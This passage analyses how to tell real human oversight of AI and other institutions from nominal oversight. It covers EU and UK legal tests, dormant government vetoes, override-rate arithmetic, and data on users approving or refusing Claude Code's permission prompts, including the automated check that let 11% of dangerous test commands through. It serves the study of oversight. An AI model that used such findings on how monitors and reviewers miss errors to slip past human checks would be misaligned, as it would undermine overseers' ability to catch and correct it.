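Managers can also accidentally make overseers less willing to override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that holding overseers accountable for their decisions may make them more attentive. But if they have to file a report after each override, they may let an error stand because they doubt they could justify the change. The Polish job centres' rule on written justifications carried the same risk.

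The frameworks also treat cost differently. For Sterz and colleagues, an option can be available even if it is unattractive. Someone who could halt a production line for no reason has the power to do so, however foolish that would be. Gaube and colleagues include cost in judging whether an intervention is feasible. Their approach is better for predicting what an operator will do about a minor fault, when stopping the line would cost more than the fault. When a worker's life is in danger, it matters more whether the operator can stop the line at all.

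Sterz and colleagues mostly describe one overseer, though they allow that several people may share responsibility. Gaube and colleagues describe an organisation with at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice that the system's accuracy is falling and retrain it, and a compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining. The hospital can then do things that none of them could do alone, but only if they each pass on what they find. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a form for documenting oversight and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other, whereas an organisation chart would have suggested that having two overseers doubled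 the protection.

Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-authored both frameworks, and Gaube and colleagues explicitly build on the earlier work, so the broad agreement between the two does not independently confirm that the list is right. Both are also mainly conceptual. Sterz and colleagues say that linking particular factors, such as motivation or training, to the four conditions will sometimes take considerable empirical research. Still, the loan officer's case shows why such conditions are necessary, even if nobody has shown that they are sufficient.

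### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act writes much of this list into law for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in decisions about jobs, credit, education and justice. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it is working;
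- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system, for example with a stop button that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

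These duties do not apply yet. The obligations for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Bauer reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I, which concerns AI in products that EU safety law already covers, start on 2 August 2028.

Together, the two articles require authority, information, skill and an override that takes effect, but they cover time and willingness much less. Neither Article 14(4) nor the staffing rule in Article 26 mentions time, although a court might decide that "support" includes it. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do and not why they do it. They add that the Act's heavy penalties give organisations a strong incentive to comply. But a penalty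 on the bank does not necessarily make a loan officer willing to slow down her queue.

Willingness would be hard to require by law. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing a system badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

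Sterz and colleagues identify other gaps. Article 14(4) requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input, so a loan officer could interpret a refusal correctly without knowing that the software had misread a salary. The article also singles out automation bias, although exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can impair oversight too. Its measures apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the legal requirements will depend on the case. Technical standards may help, but a provider that follows them gains only a presumption of compliance, and courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

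The articles also set no minimum for performance. A bank could show that its loan officers had completed their training and had the right to reverse refusals without showing what share of wrong refusals they catch.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, describes Article 14 as a standard of capability because it requires a person who can override the system, not just be present. As he reads the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a human reviewer who can't overturn a system's output doesn't take that system out of the high-risk class. But a regulator can't see this capability any better than a customer can.

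Bauer proposes that providers promise to pay customers if their oversight fails. A firm whose reviewers miss most errors would expect to pay often, so a large promise is some evidence that the firm trusts its reviewers. The promise has to exceed the value of the work because customers can't always prove a failure. If a job is worth €10,000 and customers can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise at least €20,000 to make up for the losses that nobody proves. This minimum rises if the software that checks the work uses the same AI model as the software that produced it, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes. If this reduced the share of provable failures from 50% to 40%, the minimum would rise to €25,000.

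A promise of this size is informative only if the firm could afford to pay and a court would make it pay. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human capability as an interest that would justify enforcing so large a sum. His results also come from a formal model, not observed contracts, and a firm might be wrong about its own reviewers. Even so, a costly promise would be better evidence than a training certificate, because the firm would lose money if its confidence were misplaced.

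### The test of a reviewer who can change the decision

European data protection law has an older test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said that a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee sign off each decision as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

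This test requires authority, skill and information. It also implies that the reviewer's change must take effect, because otherwise she could not change the decision. Like the AI Act, it sets no minimum time per case and does not cover whether she would dare to disagree. An employee may have the rank to reverse a decision, the training to judge it and access to the whole file, but also a daily target she can meet only if she doesn't open the file.

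Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's result without influencing it. Taken literally, this comes close to the exercise fallacy, because a careful reviewer who finds no errors also leaves every result unchanged. A better test is whether the reviewer would have changed the decision if the file had contained an error.

British law now uses a broader phrase. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took up the phrase in draft guidance in 2026. Under its earlier guidance on AI, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should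 weigh it against the available data and other relevant factors. The explicit requirements are again authority, skill and information. "Meaningful" is broad enough to cover time and willingness too, but an employer cannot work out from the word alone how to check them. The regulator's suggestion of "mystery shopping" goes further, because it would test how reviewers perform.

### Do resources show power?

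These laws mostly require an organisation to provide the means of overriding a system. A bank that infers from its stop button, training course and named reviewers that its staff can correct the system risks committing the vehicle fallacy. The risk is greatest for conditions that leave little trace on paper. Contracts and rotas can establish that a reviewer has authority and was on duty, but not that she was paying attention or that her correction reached the customer.

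In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding defends relative measures of resources against this charge. A million euros, for example, would buy much more in a poor village than at an auction for billionaires. The article also notes that the judges on some US state supreme courts vote in order of seniority. Studies have found that decisions on these courts go with the first voters more often than on courts where the judges vote in reverse or random order. Every judge has one vote, so a count of votes would miss the advantage of going first. Similarly, two loan officers may have the same right to reverse a refusal, but one may see the system's answer before forming her own view and the other afterwards.

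Dowding also distinguishes power from its use. In a passage quoted in *power and luck* (2012), he calls power a disposition that stays the same when other people's preferences change. He distinguishes outcome power, the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, from social power, the ability to influence people deliberately by changing their incentives. He says people's social power comes from the resources they bring to a bargain. He would also consider whether a group's members can act together, as well as their total resources. A large majority may have more votes and wealth than a small elite and still lose if its members can't coordinate.

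In oversight, the equivalent of Dowding's relative measure is to compare the reviewers' resources with their workload. Headcount alone does not show how many cases they can check properly. Suppose ten reviewers each work seven hours a day and together handle 2,100 cases a day. They have 4,200 minutes, or two minutes per case. If a proper check takes eight minutes, they can check 525 cases, a quarter of the total. Unless they can pick out the suspicious cases, they will properly check only about a quarter of the cases that contain errors.

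Such a calculation can refute a claim that the staff check everything properly. It can't show whether they catch all or very few of the errors in the 525 cases they do check. The office might also catch more than a quarter of all errors. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that select outputs for review, and a good one might put most of the errors into those 525 cases. The office's capacity would then depend heavily on the tool, and the reviewers would have little chance of finding errors it failed to select.

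Dowding could answer that skill, attention and a good selection tool are resources too. A complete enough list of resources would explain why one office can correct errors and another can't. But to find out how much skill and attention the reviewers have, someone would have to watch them deal with errors or draw on evidence from people who had done similar work. Pansardi argues against Dowding's reduction of power to resources and concludes that we still need a concept of power. In oversight, we can use the concept to identify which resources to count and what they are supposed to make possible.

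Dowding's account fits reviewers' dealings with other people better than their search for errors. A loan officer's rank, or a union that could defend her in a dispute, may persuade her manager to let a decision stand even if she never mentions either. Both are bargaining resources that can work without being used, because other people know about them. But a senior title doesn't make an error in a credit score easier to see. We can therefore learn a good deal from documents about whether an organisation would let a reviewer act, but much less about whether she would notice an error.

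### The argument about fictional oversight

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight "fictional human oversight" when humans appear to be in control but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. This is close to what earlier sections called nominal oversight. Reviewers may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives, and pressure from the organisation can turn their review into mere confirmation. A record that a human reviewed the decision may then provide little evidence of whether the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful one.

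Oversight can be "fictional" without deliberate pretence. A manager might write a policy in good faith for a system that produces a hundred cases a day and leave it unchanged when the number rises to a thousand. The policy would still name the same reviewers and give them the same authority, but they would have 90% less time for each case.

Kasneci and Kasneci describe their paper as a perspective piece and say that it does not estimate how common fictional oversight is. It therefore does not show that much human oversight is fictional. It does establish that an organisation can have every formal sign of oversight and still lack the capacity to oversee, so the formal signs alone don't prove that the capacity exists. Kasneci and Kasneci also accept that a high approval rate may simply reflect a good AI system.

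They propose that organisations replace claims about a "human in the loop" with tests of reviewers' power. Their recommendations include a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, clear routes for overriding or escalating a decision, and a named person responsible for the safety of the whole system. They also want organisations to decide in advance which failures would make them stop or withdraw the system.

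Most of these recommendations would improve the reviewers' means, and an organisation could again meet them on paper. The paper suggests more varied measurements. Average review time measures one of the means, the override rate measures how often reviewers use their power, and the share of planted errors they detect comes closest to measuring the ability itself. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each case but missed nearly all the planted errors, the bank would have good reason to doubt its safeguard, despite the generous staffing.

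## Powers that governments hold and rarely use

To find out whether a government still has a power it rarely uses, we have to look at the few occasions when someone tried to use it, and at how other people behave because it exists. We can't test a king or a cabinet the way a bank can test its loan officers, by slipping wrong refusals into their work and counting how many they catch. Britain and Canada offer three examples, each a power to stop something an elected parliament has passed.

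### Three powers to stop a law

A bill that has passed the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who in 1708 withheld assent from a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. She acted on the advice of her ministers, who feared that the militia would be disloyal while a French invasion fleet was at sea. So even the last refusal does not show that a monarch could block a bill that the government wanted. George V considered refusing the Irish home rule bill before the First World War, but his prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told him that two centuries of practice had settled the matter, and the king assented in 1914.

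No statute has removed the British monarch's power to refuse assent to a bill. But a king who refused on his own initiative today could expect his ministers to resign, and Parliament would probably find a way around the refusal. Three centuries of assent have created a convention, a rule that officials treat as binding although no court would enforce it. Disuse helped to destroy the power, at least as one the monarch could use against the government. It is less clear whether ministers could still use it against Parliament. British lawyers argued about that in 2019, when MPs were passing Brexit bills that the government opposed, but no minister tried it.

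Canada's constitution of 1867 lets the federal cabinet disallow, or cancel, any provincial law within a year of receiving it. The cabinet has done this more than a hundred times, most recently in 1943, when it disallowed an Alberta law that barred land sales to enemy aliens and to the Hutterites, a religious farming community. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1938 that the power still existed, and in 1981 described it as open in law but fallen into disuse. In 2019, Quebec banned some public employees from wearing religious symbols. Critics asked the cabinet to disallow the law, but it did not do so before the one-year deadline.

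The legal power to disallow provincial laws has therefore survived, but it is hard to say how much a cabinet could achieve with it. Canadian courts now strike down many of the laws that Ottawa might once have disallowed, so the cabinet has fewer reasons to use the power. A province can also pass a disallowed law again, as Manitoba did with its railway laws in the 1880s until Ottawa gave way.

Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets a British minister stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent. The bill must change the law as it applies to matters reserved to the British Parliament, and the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the change would harm the law's operation. No minister used the section during the Scottish Parliament's first 23 years. In January 2023, Alister Jack, the Secretary of State for Scotland, used it to block a bill that would have made it easier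 for people to change their legal sex. The Scottish government challenged the block in court and lost in December 2023. It did not appeal, and the bill has not become law.

In 2022, section 35 would have ranked last among these powers by record of use. Yet it worked at the first attempt, while nobody knows whether the others would. It had the advantages of a modern statute with fairly clear conditions, a single minister who could act alone, and a government willing to accept the dispute. The years of disuse did not visibly weaken it, perhaps because nobody had come to see them as a promise not to use it. The two governments' memorandum described such powers as a last resort, which did not rule out using them.

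### A veto that nobody casts

The Scottish case does not show whether section 35 had any effect before 2023. Scottish ministers may have changed earlier bills to avoid a block. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their actions to how they expect a powerful person to respond, and if they adjust enough, that person never has to act.

Suppose, for example, that a parliament proposes a budget for a programme and a president can veto it. If she does, last year's budget of €20 million continues. Parliament wants €100 million and the president wants €50 million. Each prefers a budget closer to their own figure, and each knows what the other wants.

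Last year's budget is €30 million away from the president's preferred figure, so she will sign any budget within €30 million of that figure. The highest such budget is €80 million, so Parliament proposes that amount and she signs. Without the veto, Parliament would have passed a budget of €100 million. The veto has therefore cut the budget by €20 million, although she never used it.

The result depends on what the president wants and on whether Parliament has to respect her veto:

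| The president wants | Budget if Parliament must respect a veto | Budget if Parliament can ignore a veto |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | €40 million | €100 million |
| €50 million | €80 million | €100 million |
| €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |

If the president doesn't bother to issue a veto that Parliament would ignore, the record contains no vetoes in any of the six cases. In the bottom row, the budgets are also the same, so a researcher who saw only that row could not tell a president with a real veto from one whose veto Parliament would ignore. The researcher would see the difference at once if the president began to want a smaller budget.

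A real veto also falls well short of control. The president who wants €50 million gets €80 million, which is closer to Parliament's figure than to hers. She can stop Parliament from exceeding her limit, but Parliament chooses the amount within it.

Vetoes can happen in this game when Parliament is unsure what the president wants. Suppose she wants either €50 million and will sign up to €80 million, or €40 million and will sign only up to €60 million. She would sign a proposal of €60 million in either case, but it leaves Parliament €40 million short of its goal. A proposal of €80 million leaves Parliament €20 million short if she signs and €80 million short if she vetoes. Parliament does better on average by proposing €80 million only if the chance that she will sign it is above two in three. If the chance is nine in ten, Parliament proposes €80 million and she vetoes it one time in ten. If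 the chance is six in ten, Parliament proposes €60 million and she never vetoes. The president whose preferences are harder for Parliament to predict therefore vetoes less often and gets a lower budget.

A veto can work through anticipation only if somebody knows about it and can adjust to it. The formula in the Polish job centres scored people the same way whether or not a strict clerk would read the result, so deterrence can't explain why clerks refused so few profiles. The people who design or train a system, however, can adjust it to what reviewers reject. A company that attributes a lack of overrides to deterrence should therefore be able to name who was deterred and what they changed.

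### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

American political scientists have debated this problem using the record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s many of them thought Congress had lost control of such agencies. It seldom held oversight hearings, it reviewed budgets and appointments only superficially, and its members often knew little about what the agencies did.

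Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested the view that agencies do what Congress wants. Their shorter 1982 account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains why a lack of hearings doesn't show whether Congress is in control. Congress can reward an agency through its budget and influence who gets appointed to run it, while congressional staff informally monitor its work. Hearings and investigations are a "club behind the door" for agencies that get out of hand, and the more effective the club is, the less often Congress needs it. We would therefore expect few hearings if Congress had lost control, but also if its control were nearly perfect.

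Weingast and Moran therefore looked for a change in what the overseers wanted. They measured this using ratings of members of Congress by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They found that from 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law that liberals favoured, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

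In 1977, after the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members remained from the year before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress began to oppose the FTC, and over the next two years it halted several controversial investigations and the agency's attempt to regulate television advertising aimed at children. Weingast and Moran argue that the agency had been following the old subcommittee and that the new one was reversing its predecessor's policies, though many observers thought Congress was finally regaining control of a runaway agency. They note that as late as 1977 Congress had regularly scolded the FTC for making rules too slowly.

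The clash is good evidence that Congress could restrain the FTC when it wanted to, but weaker evidence that it controlled the agency during the quiet years. The subcommittee and the agency may both have been responding to the consumer movement, in which case their views would have moved together even if neither controlled the other. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of anonymous student notes, also reports serious problems with the statistics and says that Weingast and Moran redid the work with Randall Calvert in 1986.

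The political scientist Terry Moe criticized both the theory and the evidence in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he objected that the theory shows how Congress might control an agency but gives no reason to expect that it does. Members of Congress want to be re-elected and usually have more pressing things to do than correct an agency that no longer does what they want. Even if the people an agency harms complain, Congress may respond only when the issue is getting political attention. On this view, Congress may leave an agency alone because its members don't care what the agency does.

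Moe also doubted that Congress could punish agencies effectively. A budget cut is a poor punishment for an agency that enforces a law too little, because it leaves even less money for enforcement. New legislation is a weak threat because Congress has such difficulty passing it. Congress also rarely blocks the president's choices of who runs agencies. Moe credited much of the FTC's transformation to President Nixon, who appointed two successive chairmen. They made the agency active and cleared out staff hired as political favours, although many in Congress had resisted losing those jobs.

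A third explanation for an overseer's inaction is that it has given way. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, argue that when Congress bows to a president with his own base of power, it is acquiescing because it could not easily have got its way, not delegating or neglecting the decision. They cite the president's growing role in drawing up the federal budget as a change in which Congress did not substantially get what it wanted.

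A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be satisfied with an agency, indifferent to it or unable to control it. Moe's objections mean that the rarity of hearings isn't evidence of congressional control, though they don't show which of these was true of the FTC's overseers. Only evidence about what happened when the overseers' wishes changed could support the case for control. Weingast and Moran offer evidence of this kind, but it would need to separate Congress's influence from Nixon's.

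### Power and luck

A president who wants the same budget as Parliament always gets what she wants, even if her veto is worthless. Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, criticises the idea and quotes his definitions of luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and of decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. For Barry, someone has more power the more opposition they can overcome, so power depends on how decisive they would be across many possible combinations of other people's wishes.

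Suppose a committee gets its way in 80% of decisions if it does nothing and in 95% if it intervenes. Its luck is 0.80 and its decisiveness is 0.15. A second committee gets its way in 10% of decisions if it does nothing and in 70% if it intervenes, so its luck is 0.10 and its decisiveness is 0.60. The first committee gets its way more often, although its efforts make much less difference. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the distinction with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

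A loan officer who oversees a very accurate AI system is lucky in the same way, because nearly all of her office's decisions would be right even without her.

Dowding extended the idea to what he calls systematic luck, in which some groups regularly get what they want without acting because of how society is structured. Capitalists, for example, benefit because governments that need to win the next election can't risk moving to a socialist economy. Capitalists may also have power, but that is a separate empirical question. If they are merely lucky, they won't be able to respond when someone challenges their interests.

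Lukes and Haglund think that "systematic luck" stretches the word "luck" too far. A lottery win is luck, but if the same people get what they want year after year, we should ask what keeps producing that result. They argue that capitalists limit what politicians can do by investing or declining to invest, even without intending to influence policy. Social democratic countries have also given capital less power than other countries have, which suggests that its position results from political choices rather than fate. They argue that calling this position luck treats those choices as if they were outside politics.

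Someone can have power without making any special effort to respond. But we can keep Dowding's test if we ask about the outcome instead of the response, and check whether it still follows the holder's wishes when they differ from what would otherwise have happened. A president who comes to want less money meets this test if the budget falls, whether or not she does anything. The British government met it in 2023, when its wishes conflicted with the Scottish Parliament's and the bill failed.

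Passing the test is more informative than failing it. Ottawa may dislike a Quebec law but want even more to avoid a quarrel with Quebec. If it then leaves the law alone, it has done what it preferred on balance, and we learn little about whether it could have stopped the law. A good test needs a disagreement that matters more to the holder of the power than the trouble that acting would cause.

An overseer's wishes can also change for the wrong reason. Lukes and Haglund point out that people adjust their desires to what they think they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An overseer who comes to want whatever the agency or machine produces will never disagree with it, so there will be no chance to run the test. It helps to record what she wants before she sees the result.

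### Powers that need many people to act together

Using section 35 required only one minister's decision, but many claims about power concern a group whose members would all have to act. Dowding objects that such a group may fail to get what it wants even if nobody is trying to stop it, because its members can't coordinate.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same faulty AI system, and the supplier will withdraw it only if at least 60 stop using it. Each hospital would gain €50,000 from the withdrawal but would lose €20,000 by stopping. If 60 hospitals stop, each of them is €30,000 better off. But a hospital that stops when fewer than 59 others do loses €20,000 and achieves nothing. If 60 others have already stopped, a hospital that keeps using the system gains the full €50,000. Unless the hospitals can agree on who will stop, each has good reason to wait, and the faulty system stays in use. Together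 they could force the supplier to withdraw it, but that power doesn't protect patients while the hospitals have no way to act together.

Dowding's example is Gary, Indiana, where US Steel polluted the air. The citizens might have feared losing their jobs under local clean-air rules. National rules would have removed that danger, but could have left American steelmakers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Preventing that would require worldwide rules. Each solution needs a larger group to cooperate than the one before.

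The same difficulty arises for the claim that humanity, or "we", could always switch off a dangerous AI system. Anyone who makes this claim should say who would have to act, how they would agree on when to act, and what each would lose by acting first. If a dozen governments would have to act together, evidence that each could act alone does not show that they would manage to coordinate. An agreement made in advance, with a named body that can give the order, would make this nominal power more like section 35.

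Lukes and Haglund add that a group's failure to coordinate sometimes has causes outside the group. American employers, for example, can make it hard for workers to form a union, and mining companies in the American South benefited when racism kept white strikers from joining with black workers. In the hospitals' case, we would want to know whether the supplier's contracts stop them from telling each other about faults. If the contracts don't, the patients are no safer, but the remedy is different.

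### The European Commission's new powers over AI models

The European Commission has a recent power of this kind concerning general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of these models to publish a summary of their training content, among other duties. Providers of models that pose the widest risks must also test them for weaknesses and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the Act's rules on human oversight.

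For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

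The Commission began with requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

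No fine or restriction had been reported by mid-October 2026. The Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stresses that a request is neither a finding that a company broke the law nor a penalty. An investigation would normally take longer than ten weeks, so the absence of a fine in that time is almost no evidence of whether the Commission could impose and enforce one.

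In a sign of some cooperation, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply with the Act. They may have signed because they expected enforcement, but they may also have already been following many of the code's practices, in which case the Commission was partly lucky in Barry's sense.

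The companies without summaries offer a better test, because they were visibly not doing what the Commission wanted. Some may be delaying lawfully, since models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period. If the others publish their summaries now, the Commission's requests were probably the reason. If they don't and the Commission lets the matter drop, Moe's explanation of quiet will look more plausible. If a company pays a fine but still publishes nothing, the Commission will have shown that it can punish providers, but not that it can make them comply.

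## What override records show

A cabinet may go decades without blocking a law, but an office that reviews an AI system's decisions may have thousands of chances to override it every year. Its managers can therefore calculate an override rate, the share of the system's decisions that people override. A low rate could mean that the system seldom makes mistakes or that nobody is checking, and the rate alone can't show which is true.

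### Three offices with the same rate

Some overrides correct errors and others spoil correct outputs, so the rate has two parts:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Here r is the override rate and e is the share of outputs that are wrong. The chance that reviewers override a wrong output is h, and the chance that they override a correct one, the false alarm rate, is f. Suppose that three offices each handle 10,000 cases and record 100 overrides:

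| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that reviewers override a wrong output (h) | 100% | 20% | 1% |
| False alarm rate (f) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 400 | 990 |
| Override rate (r) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Office A catches every error, Office B misses four out of five, and reviewers in Office C are as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one, yet all three offices would report the same override rate.

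An auditor could begin by rechecking the overrides. All 100 were justified in both Office A and Office B, but only 10 were in Office C. To distinguish A from B, she also has to recheck some of the outputs that the reviewers accepted. In a random sample of 500 accepted outputs, she would expect to find no errors in Office A, about 20 in Office B and about 50 in Office C. If she found 20 in Office B, she would estimate that about 400 of its 9,900 accepted outputs were wrong. The reviewers there would then have caught 100 of about 500 errors, so h is about 20%. Planting errors is a more direct way to estimate h.

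All this assumes that the auditor can recognise an error. She can check whether a system misread a salary, but a forecast is harder to judge. If a system rates a child as low-risk and the child later comes to harm, the rating may still have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

The override rate does set some limits. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, so the share of errors they catch, h, can't be higher than the override rate, r, divided by the error rate, e. If independent evidence shows that 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, and possibly none. If they override 8%, at least 3% of all cases must be overrides of correct outputs.

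Changes in the rate can reveal more. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%, and the reviewers work as before. The override rate would rise from 1% to 5% with Office A's reviewers but stay at 1% with Office C's, however bad the system became. For each percentage point that e rises, r changes by h − f points, so a rise in overrides after a known fault is evidence that reviewers can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because developers may have stopped the system from producing outputs they expect reviewers to reject.

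### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from the company Anthropic that writes and runs computer programs. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, but users could approve everything automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, based on millions of interactions (reprinted in the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). New users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* explains that "new" meant fewer than 50 sessions, and that the rate passed 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of Claude's work), compared with about 5% for new users.

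Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching Claude work and interrupting it. Their oversight would therefore appear lower if measured only by approvals and higher if measured only by interruptions.

The increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users oversee Claude better, either. Suppose Claude goes wrong in 10% of turns, and new users interrupt half of those turns and no others. They would interrupt 5% of all turns. Experienced users would interrupt 9% if they stopped Claude in nine out of ten of the turns where it went wrong. But they would also interrupt 9% if they still stopped it in only half of those turns, but gave it harder work and it went wrong in 18% of turns. They would then be no better at noticing errors, and would miss them in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of mind.

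Anthropic thought the gradual growth of auto-approval suggested that users' trust was building steadily, though it noted that some users may simply have been adjusting the default settings to their taste. Trust can grow because a user has learned to recognise trouble, or because she hasn't run into any yet. In a passage that jc-aiwiki quotes, Anthropic argued against rules that would make people approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to focus on whether people are in a position to oversee the agent effectively. That is a matter of capacity, which the shares of sessions and turns don't measure.

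Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may also have more to object to, because there are many reasonable ways to approach a project and the user may prefer another one.

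The 97% also leaves out every action that users had approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

In an experiment that bears more directly on capacity, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment where one permission prompt, partway through each session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Their own files were not at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects.

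The experiment suggests that ordinary refusals have little to do with danger. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. So either users are much better at catching dangerous commands in their own work than the testers were, or they refuse mostly for other reasons, such as preferring a different method.

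Anthropic was making a case for its own product, an automated check called auto mode that replaces most of the prompts. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

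Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Its users see far fewer prompts, and these tend to appear after the automated check has blocked an action. Later refusal rates will therefore measure a different task from the one that produced the 3%.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Public services produced similar records years before AI agents did. In Polish job centres, clerks changed only 0.58% of the profiles the computer recommended, according to official figures in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. But 49.3% of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, which showed that they had the authority to do so and that the software would accept the change. The others may have had the same power without using it.

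The override rate was low even though many local job centres were dissatisfied with the system. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of the centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

Nobody could have calculated how many errors the clerks caught, because there was no agreed standard for a wrong profile. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of the unemployed in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, without statistically analysing what unemployed people needed. Not every change helped the person concerned. The training materials told clerks that they could change a profile if someone's attitude didn't seem to match his answers. Staff in one office said that they would make sure a homeless person was put in the third profile, which offered almost no help, whatever the computer recommended.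 Such a change raises the override rate by as much as one that moves somebody out of the third profile.

Courts and campaigners eventually brought the profiling to an end, which the clerks' overrides had not done. The country's human rights commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which personal data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the clerks' capacity to oversee the system, groups the influences on that capacity under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Most of these influences are outside the individual clerk, and an override rate combines them all in one number.

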